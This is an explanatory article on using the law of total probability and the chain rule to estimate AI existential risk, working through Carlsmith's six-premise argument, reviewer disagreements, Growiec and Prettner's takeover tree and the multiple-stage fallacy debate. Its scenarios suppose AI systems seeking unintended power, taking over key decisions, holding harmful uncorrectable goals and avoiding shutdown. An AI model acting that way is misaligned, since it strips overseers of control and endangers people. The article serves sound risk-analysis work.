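# The law of total probability in scenario-weighted estimates of AI risk

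## The law of total probability and what it requires

The law of total probability is a theorem that gives the chance of an event by splitting the world into cases. For each case, it multiplies the chance that the case occurs by the chance of the event in that case. The sum of these products is the overall chance of the event.

The rule matters for artificial intelligence because nobody can count how often advanced AI has led to disaster. Forecasters instead estimate how likely various futures are and how dangerous each would be, then combine the answers. They usually want the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically and permanently reduces the potential value of humanity's future. This includes both extinction and survival in a permanently diminished state. A single published figure for such an outcome, such as 10%, is often the result of a short calculation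 that combines several judgements.

### Conditional probability

The basic ingredient is conditional probability, written P(A|B): the probability of A on the supposition that B is true. Its definition is a ratio.

P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) illustrates the ratio with American death rates. Roughly 275 million Americans were alive on January 1, 2000, and 2.4 million of them died that year, so a randomly chosen American had a 0.87% chance of dying. About 16.6 million were 75 or older, and 1.36 million of these died. The probability of death given an age of 75 or older is therefore 1.36 divided by 16.6, or 8.2%.

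The order of the two events in a conditional probability matters. Older people made up 1.36 million of the 2.4 million deaths, so the probability of old age given death is 57%, which is different from the probability of death given old age. Similarly, estimates of AI risk require the probability of a catastrophe given fast AI progress, which differs from the probability that progress was fast given a catastrophe.

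The ratio is also undefined when P(B) is zero, and MIT OpenCourseWare's textbook chapter *Conditional Probability* (2010) includes this restriction in its definition. This rarely causes trouble in practice, because a case with zero probability adds nothing to the total and can be left out.

In a population of people, the conditional probability P(A|B) is the share of those with trait B who also have trait A. Forecasts about AI need a different interpretation because there is only one future. On the subjectivist view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, P(A|B) measures how confident a person is in A, supposing that B is true. Most numbers in AI risk estimates are opinions of this kind, and the rules of probability limit which opinions a person can consistently hold together.

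### From a partition to the law

A partition is a set of cases that are mutually exclusive, meaning no two can be true together, and exhaustive, meaning at least one must be true. Arbital, an online explanatory site, explains these conditions in its entry *Mutually exclusive and exhaustive*. The probabilities of the cases therefore add up to 1. "It rains tomorrow" and "it does not rain tomorrow" form a partition, but "it rains tomorrow" and "it is windy tomorrow" do not, because both or neither could happen.

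Now take any event A and any partition B₁, B₂, … Bₙ. If A happens, it happens together with exactly one of the cases, so its probability splits into separate pieces. Rearranging the definition of conditional probability turns each piece into a product:

P(A) = P(A and B₁) + P(A and B₂) + … + P(A and Bₙ)

P(A) = P(A|B₁) × P(B₁) + P(A|B₂) × P(B₂) + … + P(A|Bₙ) × P(Bₙ)

That is the whole proof, and *Law of Total Probability*, an online course page, derives the result from the axioms of probability in the same way. The first line requires the cases to form a partition, and the second uses only the definition. Neither line requires the cases to cause the event or any events to be independent.

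Older people were 6.04% of the population and had an 8.2% chance of dying. The other 93.96% had about a 0.40% chance. Multiplying each group's share of the population by its chance of dying and adding the results gives 0.87%, which matches the death rate for the country as a whole.

The law has several names. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists its two-case form as "mixing", and Soch's *Law of marginal probability* (2020) also calls it the "sum rule". Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, part of a guide by alexei, Rogstad, Yudkowsky and others, also uses the name "law of marginal probability". There the law supplies the denominator of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis after seeing new evidence. The denominator is the overall probability of the evidence across all the hypotheses, which is needed to work out how strongly the evidence favors any one of them.

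The guide's example is a bathtub full of coins, some of them biased. Of these coins, 40% land heads half the time, 35% land heads 70% of the time, and 25% land heads only 20% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it once. The chance of heads is:

P(heads) = (0.50 × 0.40) + (0.70 × 0.35) + (0.20 × 0.25) = 0.20 + 0.245 + 0.05 = 0.495

Bayes' rule then uses this total to calculate the probability that the coin is the type that favors heads, given that one flip landed heads. That type contributed 0.245 of the 0.495, so the probability is 0.245 / 0.495, or about 49.49%. Its closeness to the 49.5% chance of heads is a coincidence.

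The coin example also shows that the law produces a weighted average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayes’ Theorem* treats the partition as the possible results of an experiment. The overall probability is then the expected value of the probability one would hold after seeing the result. An average cannot lie outside the range of the values averaged, so the chance of heads must be between 20% and 70%, whatever mixture of coins the bathtub holds.

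Researchers can use the law of total probability to test whether a person's forecasts are coherent. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked several groups for the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Economists' answers averaged 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%, respectively. Respondents also forecast economic outcomes, such as GDP growth, overall and within each scenario. If someone's overall growth forecast lies above or below all three of their scenario forecasts, no set of scenario probabilities can reconcile them.

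Many people failed this test. The researchers excluded forecasts that broke the rule, which cut the sample for GDP growth from 401 to 261 among the general public, but only from 69 to 64 among economists. This comparison somewhat favors the economists, because the researchers had invited the experts to revise flagged answers but had not contacted the public. Removing the incoherent forecasts barely changed the group medians.

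### Missing cases and double counting

The same arithmetic applies to a catastrophe. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Suppose a forecaster divides the future into three cases and gives each a weight and a risk of catastrophe.

| Case (invented) | Weight | Risk in that case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast AI progress | 0.3 | 20% | 6.0% |
| Slow AI progress | 0.5 | 5% | 2.5% |
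| No advanced AI | 0.2 | 0% | 0.0% |
| Total | 1.0 | | 8.5% |

The 8.5% is correct only if the three cases cover every possibility. Suppose they have a combined probability of only 90%, perhaps because progress could stall for a decade and then resume in a form that fits none of the descriptions. If the three cases keep the same proportions, their weights shrink to 0.27, 0.45 and 0.18, and together they contribute 7.65%. If the missing tenth carries a 30% risk, it adds 3 percentage points, bringing the total to 10.65%, with more than a quarter of the risk coming from outcomes outside the three cases.

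If the weights add up to only 0.9, a forecaster can scale them up to 1, which restores the original 8.5%. This assumes that the cases making up the missing 0.1 of probability are, on average, exactly as dangerous as the cases on the list.

Adding a residual branch, a final case called "none of the above", makes any list of scenarios formally exhaustive. Philosophers of science call this case the catchall hypothesis. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* defines it as the hypothesis that all the available theories are false, citing work by Abner Shimony from 1970. Adding the case doesn't settle what weight or risk to give it, and a case described only by what it is not gives little basis for estimating either. A remark from a debate among statisticians, reproduced in *The Bayesian “catch-all” factor* (2014), is that the device is workable provided one can believe in good faith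 that "something else" is rather improbable. That condition is hard to meet for a technology without precedent.

Engineers have faced this difficulty even with far better data. In a paper published by IAPSAM, an association for probabilistic safety assessment, John Garrick calls incompleteness the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis. His example is the nuclear power plant, whose risk assessments are often considered the most mature in the field.

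A survey can sometimes word its question so that it needs no residual branch. Karger and colleagues asked which of three descriptions of the world in 2030 a panel of experts would most often choose as the best match, not whether the world would match one of them exactly. Ties aside, one description will be chosen most often, so the three cases are exhaustive by construction. However, this makes each case broad. "Rapid" includes every future that looks more like the rapid description than like the other two, and a respondent's forecast for that case has to average over all of them.

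Overlapping cases cause the opposite error. In the invented example, suppose the forecaster lists "fast progress", "slow progress" and "an AI arms race between states", and gives the arms race a probability of 0.2 and a risk of 20%. The weights are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, which add up to 1, and the sum comes to 12.5%. But an arms race can only happen in a world with fast or slow progress. The risk from those worlds is already in the table, so the extra 4 percentage points count it again. The weights still add up to 1 because the list also omits the case in which nobody builds advanced AI, so a total of 1 is necessary for a partition but does not prove that the cases form one.

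The outcomes can overlap as well. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three endpoints: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent human disempowerment, in which people lose any meaningful influence over civilization's future. They note that these events may overlap. Adding up three separate probabilities would then overstate the chance that at least one of them occurs. For two overlapping events the correct formula subtracts the shared part:

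P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

### Chains of steps

Many AI risk estimates do not look like a list of cases. They look like a sequence of steps: someone builds a powerful system, the system has harmful goals, people fail to stop it, and so on. The mathematics behind such a sequence is the chain rule. The probability that several things all happen is the first one's probability times each later one's probability given all the earlier ones. For three events:

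P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

The conditions on each probability are essential, as MIT OpenCourseWare shows with the example of a hockey team in a best-of-three tournament. The team has a 1/2 chance of winning the first game. Its chance of winning the next game is 2/3 after a win and 1/3 after a loss. The chance of winning the first two games is therefore 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. Before the tournament starts, the team's chance of winning the second game is also 1/2, but multiplying 1/2 by 1/2 would give 1/4, which is too low because winning the first game makes winning the second more likely.

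A tree diagram shows all the ways the tournament can go. Each branch has a conditional probability, and multiplying these along a path gives the probability of that path. The team can take the title by winning the first two games (1/3), by winning, losing and winning again (1/18), or by losing and then winning twice (1/9). The three paths add up to 1/2, so counting only the most obvious one, two straight wins, would miss a third of the team's chances.

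So a multi-step argument computes one path through a tree, and the law of total probability adds up the paths. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, draw such a tree for transformative AI, by which they mean AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans. Their tree has four branching points:

- p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives within a set period.
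- p₂ is the probability that it takes over key decisions, given that it arrives.
- p₃ is the probability that its goals conflict with human flourishing, given a takeover.
- p₄ is the probability that it cannot correct its goals if they later turn out to be harmful, given that they were good at the start.

Two paths end in what the economists call doom, meaning extinction or permanent disempowerment:

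P(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If every step has a 50% probability, the path with bad goals from the start contributes 12.5% and the path on which things go wrong later contributes 6.25%, for a total of about 19%. An argument that stopped after the first three steps would give 12.5%, even if its multiplication was correct. This is why Joseph Carlsmith's step-by-step report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), describes estimates based on its premises as lower bounds.

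In the tree's remaining three paths, transformative AI does not arrive in time (50% probability), arrives without taking over (25%), or takes over and the outcome is good (6.25%). Growiec and Prettner assign all three a risk of zero. They acknowledge that their focus on takeover leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse by people, and that the total risk is therefore higher than their tree implies. If the "no takeover" path had a 10% risk of catastrophe from misuse (another invented number), the total would rise by 2.5 percentage points.

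### The identity and its inputs

The law of total probability holds for any event and any true partition, whoever supplies the numbers, so none of these corrections casts doubt on it. But correct arithmetic is not evidence that the numbers themselves are good.

Growiec and Prettner's illustrative scenarios show that very different beliefs can produce almost the same result. Setting all four probabilities in their formula at 50% yields 19%. If transformative AI is certain to arrive but has only a 30% chance of taking over, a 30% chance of bad goals after a takeover and a 50% chance of being unable to correct good ones, the formula yields 20%. The two sets of beliefs differ on how likely the technology is to arrive and how likely people are to keep control of it. The economists present these values as numerical illustrations and say that they know of no expert estimates for the four probabilities.

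People who agree on nearly everything can also reach very different totals. In the invented table, raising the risk under slow progress from 5% to 15% moves the total from 8.5% to 13.5%. Both totals satisfy the law of total probability, so choosing between them requires evidence about what slow AI progress would be like.

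## The case for estimating AI risk step by step

A forecaster who gives only a total probability, such as 10%, leaves other people little to examine. Supporters of step-by-step estimates want forecasters to show the parts, because each part is a separate claim that someone can dispute with its own evidence. A prominent example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Joseph Carlsmith released in April 2021 while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization.

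### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report concerns one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have and people permanently lose control. A system that makes plans may find that money, computing power or influence over people helps it reach almost any goal. Carlsmith divides the argument for this risk into six premises about the period up to 2070, and he estimates the probability of each one assuming that all the earlier premises are true.

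| | Premise, in plain words | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make plans, and that understand how gaining power would affect the world | 65% |
| 2 | People have strong incentives to build such systems | 80% |
| 3 | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
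| 4 | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5 | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6 | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The chain rule then gives the probability that all six are true:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%

Carlsmith explains most of his numbers, so readers can see what evidence would change them. The 20% chance that premise 2 is false comes mainly from the possibility that collections of specialized systems could do the work without any strategic planning. On premise 3, he notes that developers currently train systems by selecting for behavior, without directly controlling or understanding the systems' objectives, though he also expects ordinary testing to expose many problems before deployment. On premise 5, he points out that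 $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far less severe than humans losing control.

Premise 4 shows how much the conditions matter. The 65% probability of a trillion-dollar failure applies only to worlds in which dangerous systems are much easier to build than safe ones and people have strong incentives to build them. Carlsmith says these assumptions raise the probability a lot. Without them, such a failure might seem unlikely, since companies and governments have strong reasons to prevent one.

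The structure also lets readers replace a number they disagree with. Carlsmith invites them to do this for premise 1, which rests on his own forecast of AI progress. A reader who is certain that the technology will arrive by 2070 multiplies only the other five probabilities and gets 7.9% instead of 5.1%, without changing any opinion about safety.

### Why use numbers, and why use six

Carlsmith calls his numbers rough and unstable. He gives them anyway because he thinks they communicate his views better than a phrase like "significant risk" and make disagreement more productive. One reader might take "significant risk" to mean 1% and another 30%, and they could agree that the risk is significant without noticing the difference.

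Carlsmith also argues that forecasters who use very few premises can overlook how many things must be true for their conclusion to hold. Someone who directly estimates the chance of an AI takeover may forget that it requires people to build dangerous systems, deploy them and then fail to contain them. He acknowledges that a long list of premises can introduce biases of its own, and as a partial check he rewords the argument in shorter and more optimistic forms in an appendix.

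Multiplication also shows how uncertainty about the parts affects the total. Carlsmith's low-end and high-end values for the six premises gave results ranging from about 1% to about 40%. Raising the first five probabilities by 10 to 20 percentage points each, to 80%, 90%, 60%, 80% and 60%, brings the product to almost 20%, nearly four times the original figure.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%. The note does not revise the six probabilities, so the new estimate lacks the main advantage of the old one. A reader cannot tell whether he had come to expect faster progress, harder technical problems or a weaker response from society.

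### Sorting futures by the first false premise

Carlsmith's product covers only the path on which every premise is true. We can sort the other paths by the first premise that turns out to be false. Together with the original path, this gives seven cases. Exactly one of them must occur, so they form a partition.

| Case | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 is false | 0.35 | 35.0% |
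| Premise 2 is the first to fail | 0.65 × 0.20 | 13.0% |
| Premise 3 is the first to fail | 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.60 | 31.2% |
| Premise 4 is the first to fail | 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.35 | 7.3% |
| Premise 5 is the first to fail | 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.60 | 8.1% |
| Only premise 6 is false | 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.05 | 0.3% |
| No premise is false | the product of all six | 5.1% |

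The table shows why Carlsmith was optimistic in 2021. About two-thirds of the probability falls in two cases, one in which the technology does not arrive by 2070 and one in which it does, but making it safe is not much harder than making it dangerous. Only 8.1% falls in futures where AI systems do enormous damage by seeking power and people then stop them from taking over.

Treating the product as the whole risk assumes that the first six cases carry no risk. Carlsmith does not believe this, and his examples of exceptions fit into particular rows of the table. AI systems less advanced than those in premise 1 might seek power. Someone might build the advanced kind out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in premise 2. People might also deploy a dangerous system by accident, even if it did not look attractive in the way premise 3 describes.

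If r is the average risk across the first six cases, the total is:

P(catastrophe) = 5.1% + 94.9% × r

If the cases that the original product ignores carry an average risk of 2%, the total rises to 7.0%. If their average risk is 10%, the total rises to 14.6%, and almost two-thirds of it comes from those cases. Carlsmith says he would add "a percentage point or two" for scenarios that do not fit his premises, which corresponds to an average risk of roughly 1% to 2%. He calls this adjustment especially unprincipled, though he also says he would be far less worried if he learned that one of the premises was false.

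The value of r depends on which event the forecaster is estimating. Carlsmith counts only catastrophes that AI systems cause by seeking power. Someone who also counts deliberate misuse of AI needs a higher value, because misuse does not require most of the six premises. The product is a lower bound only if the six probabilities are right. If Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3 is much too high, the true risk could be below 5%.

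A forecaster can also list the ways humanity could survive and multiply the chances that each one fails. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) uses such a list to roughly estimate the risk. In one of its stories, people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Leaving out a way to survive makes this kind of estimate too high, whereas Carlsmith's estimate is too low if it leaves out a way to fail.

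### Where the reviewers disagree

Twelve outside reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their own probabilities. Their overall estimates range from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI). The table compares Carlsmith's estimates with those of six reviewers, and its numbered columns correspond to the six premises.

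| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 1.7% | 2% |
| Anonymous reviewer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
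| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

The totals alone would hide much of the disagreement. Wallace and the anonymous reviewer both estimate 2%, but for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubts that the technology will arrive by 2070 but thinks a trillion-dollar failure is very likely if the first three premises hold. The anonymous reviewer expects the technology to arrive but also expects people to prevent such failures, partly because of warnings from smaller incidents. If powerful systems appeared soon, Wallace would have reason to worry much more, whereas the anonymous reviewer already expects them to appear.

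Aschenbrenner's total is a tenth of Carlsmith's, yet the two agree exactly on premises 2, 3 and 4. The gap comes from smaller disagreements about when the technology arrives, whether people can correct failures, and how bad a world controlled by AI would be.

Thorstad's total is more than 200,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, and most of the difference comes from two premises. His probability is 400 times lower for premise 3 and 80 times lower for premise 5. He is more confident than Carlsmith that the technology will arrive. In his review, he asked for a stronger argument for instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same useful means, including power. Thorstad (2026) develops this objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, arguing that none of the leading defenses establishes a version of the thesis strong enough to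 support the worry about power-seeking AI. Someone who wants to change Thorstad's mind could therefore start with the argument for instrumental convergence, whereas a forecast of faster AI progress would not help.

The reviewers' stated totals are not an independent check on the method, because the reviewers may have calculated them by multiplying their own probabilities for the steps. For ten of the twelve reviewers, including Soares, the total is within about a percentage point of that product. A better test would be to ask people for a total before they saw the steps.

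Kokotajlo is the clear exception. His stated total is 65%, but his probabilities for the premises multiply to 44%. The two figures are consistent if the average risk is about 38% in futures where at least one premise is false. He may instead have distrusted the multiplication, since he expressed concern in his review that splitting an argument into many stages can mislead. Lifland dealt with the missing cases more explicitly, giving 30% for Carlsmith's scenario and about 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI.

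### Conditional forecasts with two cases

Forecasters can use a much smaller partition to look for the source of a disagreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, brought together 11 people skeptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments, and the concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields. Over eight weeks in 2023, the participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their forecasts of an existential catastrophe by 2100.

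Each crux creates two cases, one for each answer. The researchers describe a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and gives a crux a 20% chance of coming true. If it does, the participant's risk estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it does not, the estimate rises to 29.7%. A skeptic with a 1% estimate might have a crux that is equally likely but works in the other direction, raising the risk to 3.37% if it comes true and lowering it to 0.41% if it does not. Both sets of numbers satisfy the law of total probability:

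Concerned: (0.20 × 6.2%) + (0.80 × 29.7%) = 25.0%

Skeptic: (0.20 × 3.37%) + (0.80 × 0.41%) = 1.0%

A forecaster's estimates under the two possible answers to a question, weighted by the probability of each answer, must average to their current estimate. They therefore can't consistently expect learning the answer to raise their estimate. A question is a useful crux if its two answers would lead to very different estimates.

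One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, which evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find dangerous capabilities such as self-replication and avoiding shutdown. But the researchers calculated that the answer would narrow the typical gap between a skeptic and a concerned participant only slightly, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The exercise was more successful at ruling out explanations for the disagreement. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in most economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They therefore disagreed mostly about how often AI systems would then develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. They also disagreed about the value of theoretical arguments with many steps, which the skeptics tended to distrust.

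Locating the disagreement did not resolve it. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% during the project, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The organizers chose a small number of people who strongly disagreed, so these medians do not represent experts or forecasters in general.

### How researchers use the method now

Recent work uses more elaborate structures than a single chain. Growiec and Prettner try out different values in their four-part formula, including a set that roughly reproduces the 50% estimate of the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. It gives transformative AI a 70% chance of arriving, a 90% chance of then taking over, a 40% chance of having bad goals from the start, and a 60% chance of being unable to correct its goals if they were good at first. The two paths to catastrophe contribute:

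(0.7 × 0.9 × 0.4) + (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 25.2% + 22.7% = 47.9%

The second path contributes almost half of the risk. These inputs, too, are the economists' illustrations and not Hinton's opinions.

The economists also have a reason to care about the safe branches. In their model, economic growth stays close to normal if transformative AI never arrives, speeds up if it arrives under human control, and explodes only if AI takes over. Two forecasts with the same total risk can therefore imply very different benefits, and a government deciding how much risk to accept would need to know the probability of each branch.

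Engineers have used similar methods for decades. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces them to the nuclear and aerospace industries of the mid-twentieth century. A 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety was the first to use event trees and fault trees on a large scale. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a loss of coolant, and follows what could happen as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backward through the combinations of failures that could cause it.

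*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the method is hard to transfer to AI. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers with known failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a modern AI system this way. An AI system may also fail in ways nobody anticipated. The paper's framework therefore starts with a broad list of the system's capabilities, knowledge and opportunities to act, and assessors trace how each could lead to harm. They place likelihood and severity in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the assumptions behind each judgement. These bands are less precise than Carlsmith's percentages, but probably closer to what the evidence can support.

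Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts and compared two newer approaches. The first takes a specific scenario, such as a cyberattack, and combines the frequency of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds at every step, and the damage a successful attempt causes. The second uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each one's probability depends on those that influence it.

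The difference matters because most current models treat their inputs as independent, an assumption that Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system has a 50% chance of being highly capable. If it is, each of two steps in an attack has a 90% chance of success, and if it is not, each has a 10% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, so assuming independence gives a 25% chance that both succeed. Splitting the calculation by capability gives a higher answer:

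(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 41%

Modeling every such connection quickly becomes impractical, since ten variables have 45 possible pairs. The workshop report warns that many methods may in effect give lower bounds because they include only some of the ways AI could cause harm. Such estimates can still help people compare safety measures, but they are less suitable for showing that a system is safe enough to release.

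Sienicki and Sienicki guard against one such omission by keeping a second branch in their formula. They divide futures by whether AI contributes to a civilization-scale catastrophe:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(existential outcome | catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without such a catastrophe)

The last term covers futures in which, without any single disaster, people gradually hand decisions to AI until they can no longer take back control. The paper does not estimate either branch, but leaving out the second would mean assuming its probability is zero.

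Estimating risk step by step also helps people avoid judging a safety measure by a conditional probability alone. Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 20% chance of becoming permanent, so the risk of a permanent catastrophe from this branch is 2%. A new safeguard that prevents mostly milder catastrophes might cut the chance of a catastrophe to 4% but leave the remaining ones with a 40% chance of becoming permanent. The conditional probability would double, but the risk from this branch would fall to 1.6%.

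## The case that multiplying stages makes the risk look too small

Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to about 5%, and some of his reviewers think the method pushed that number down. They accept the chain rule but object that people who assign probabilities to a long list of steps make predictable mistakes, most of which make the final answer too small.

### Six stages for Donald Trump

The standard example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive, from a crowded early race to a possible fight at the party convention, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Six 50% chances multiply to about 1.6%. By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's numbers for the last two implied a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction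 markets put it at about 75%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote about the case that month. He calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone splits an outcome into many stages, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies the probabilities to get a small number. Almost any event can look improbable this way, including events that happened. People may even think they are being careful by listing many stages, because doing so guards against the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a detailed event more probable than a broader one that contains it.

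Yudkowsky objects to the 50% figures for the last two stages, because a candidate who had already survived four stages was probably much stronger than Silver had imagined. He does not insist that 2% was unreasonable in 2015, since Trump's success surprised many people.

Silver later agreed that the forecast was too low. Morris (2016) reported on his postmortem that May, and *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, quotes his view that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. The error at each stage did not have to be large, because six stages at 70% multiply to 12%, more than seven times the result for six stages at 50%.

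One nomination cannot show how often the method fails. The comparison with the markets is also a little unfair to Silver, because bettors in March knew that Trump had passed four stages and had also seen how large his victories were and how his rivals were doing.

### Stages that share a cause

Yudkowsky suspects that Silver did not condition the later stages on the earlier ones. He thinks Silver pictured the Trump of August 2015 and asked how that candidate would do at each stage.

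As in the example of the two-step cyberattack, multiplying average chances gives too low an answer when the stages share a cause, and a third stage makes the error larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outcome requires three stages and there are two equally likely worlds. Each stage has a 90% chance of going through in the favorable world and a 10% chance in the unfavorable one. Each stage therefore has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying these averages gives:

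0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

The law of total probability, with the two worlds as the partition, gives almost three times as much:

(0.5 × 0.9³) + (0.5 × 0.1³) = 36.5%

The first calculation ignores what each success reveals about the world. After one success, the favorable world is 90% likely and the second stage has an 82% chance. After two, the favorable world is almost 99% likely and the third stage has an 89% chance. With these conditional probabilities, the chain rule gives the right answer:

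0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 = 36.5%

A correctly conditioned product is therefore exact, however many stages it has. Yudkowsky replies that people find the conditioning very hard, even when they know they should do it. Someone estimating the third stage in advance would have to raise their estimate from 50% to 89% because of two events they have only imagined.

Nate Soares raises the same problem in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, which includes Carlsmith's replies. Soares argues that if the future passes through several stages that someone named in advance, some underlying force is probably driving all of them, so the probabilities of the later stages should be very high. Carlsmith agrees and suggests candidates for that force, such as very rapid AI progress or a civilization that handles problems badly in general. But he doubts that one cause connects everything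 on his list. For instance, the difficulty of making AI safe seems to have little to do with when advanced AI arrives.

Carlsmith partly accepted Soares's objection to premise 5, the step from a trillion-dollar failure to a permanent loss of human power. Soares thinks few AI systems would be capable of the first but not the second. Carlsmith replied that he had been considering a higher probability for this reason. Raising it from 40% to, say, 60% would increase his total from 5.1% to 7.7%.

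Conditioning on an earlier stage can also lower the probability of a later one. Carlsmith describes a rogue AI system that kills 50 million people before anyone stops it, and expects the backlash to include research bans and intense international cooperation. Such a disaster would make a later takeover less likely. Soares accepts that it might change people's behavior, but he expects such a limited disaster to be rare. When one stage makes the next less likely, ignoring the connection makes the product too high, so the direction of the error depends on how the stages affect each other.

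Carlsmith solves this by making the common cause a premise. A forecaster in 2015 could have applied the law of total probability to two cases, one where Trump was a very effective campaigner and one where he wasn't. The forecaster would multiply the chance that he was by his chance of winning if he was, then add the chance that he wasn't and won anyway.

Carlsmith also points out that some outcomes do require many things to happen. His example is a person who wins the lottery and is soon afterwards struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps correctly makes this outcome very unlikely.

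### Kaufman's defense

Yudkowsky also criticized the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work. Cryonics is the freezing of people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that he had conditioned each probability on the earlier steps going well and had explained this in a footnote. For example, he thought it fairly unlikely that running a simulation of his brain would be too expensive, because a society that had reached that stage would probably have very cheap computers.

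Kaufman admits that it is hard to imagine several surprising successes and fully absorb what they would mean. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post illustrates this with Kaufman's own estimate of roughly a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, one explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, in which case most of the later steps would also be less likely to fail. Kaufman listed about 30 ways to fail, and it is hard to adjust all of their probabilities for an insight like this.

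Kaufman still thinks the method is good in general. Businesses use it to predict how many people will complete a series of steps, such as those leading to a purchase, and he says this works much better than guessing the final rate directly. But a business can usually measure how many people complete each step, and nobody has observed the steps to an AI takeover. Kaufman also asked for more examples of the method succeeding or failing, since Yudkowsky had offered only two. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that the top forecasters used the method all the time. This is only a recollection, but it is some evidence against dismissing the method altogether.

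### Reluctance to give extreme numbers

A forecaster may understand how the stages are connected and still hesitate to assign a probability as high as 98%. The effect of this hesitation grows with the number of stages. Ten stages at 80% multiply to 11%, but ten stages at 98% multiply to 82%. Someone who uses both numbers to mean "probably" could arrive at either of these very different estimates.

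Yudkowsky thinks warnings about overconfidence make this worse. In March 2016 the market's probability for Trump was equivalent to something like a 90% chance at one of the remaining stages and 80% at the other. He says a forecaster who gave those numbers without a market price to point to would have sounded overconfident. Another commenter on his post was much more worried about the opposite problem, that crude and badly thought-out models make people too confident.

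Soares applies the objection to Carlsmith's report. A forecaster who tries to look reasonably uncertain will give each of n steps a probability near one half, so the product will be near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the method.

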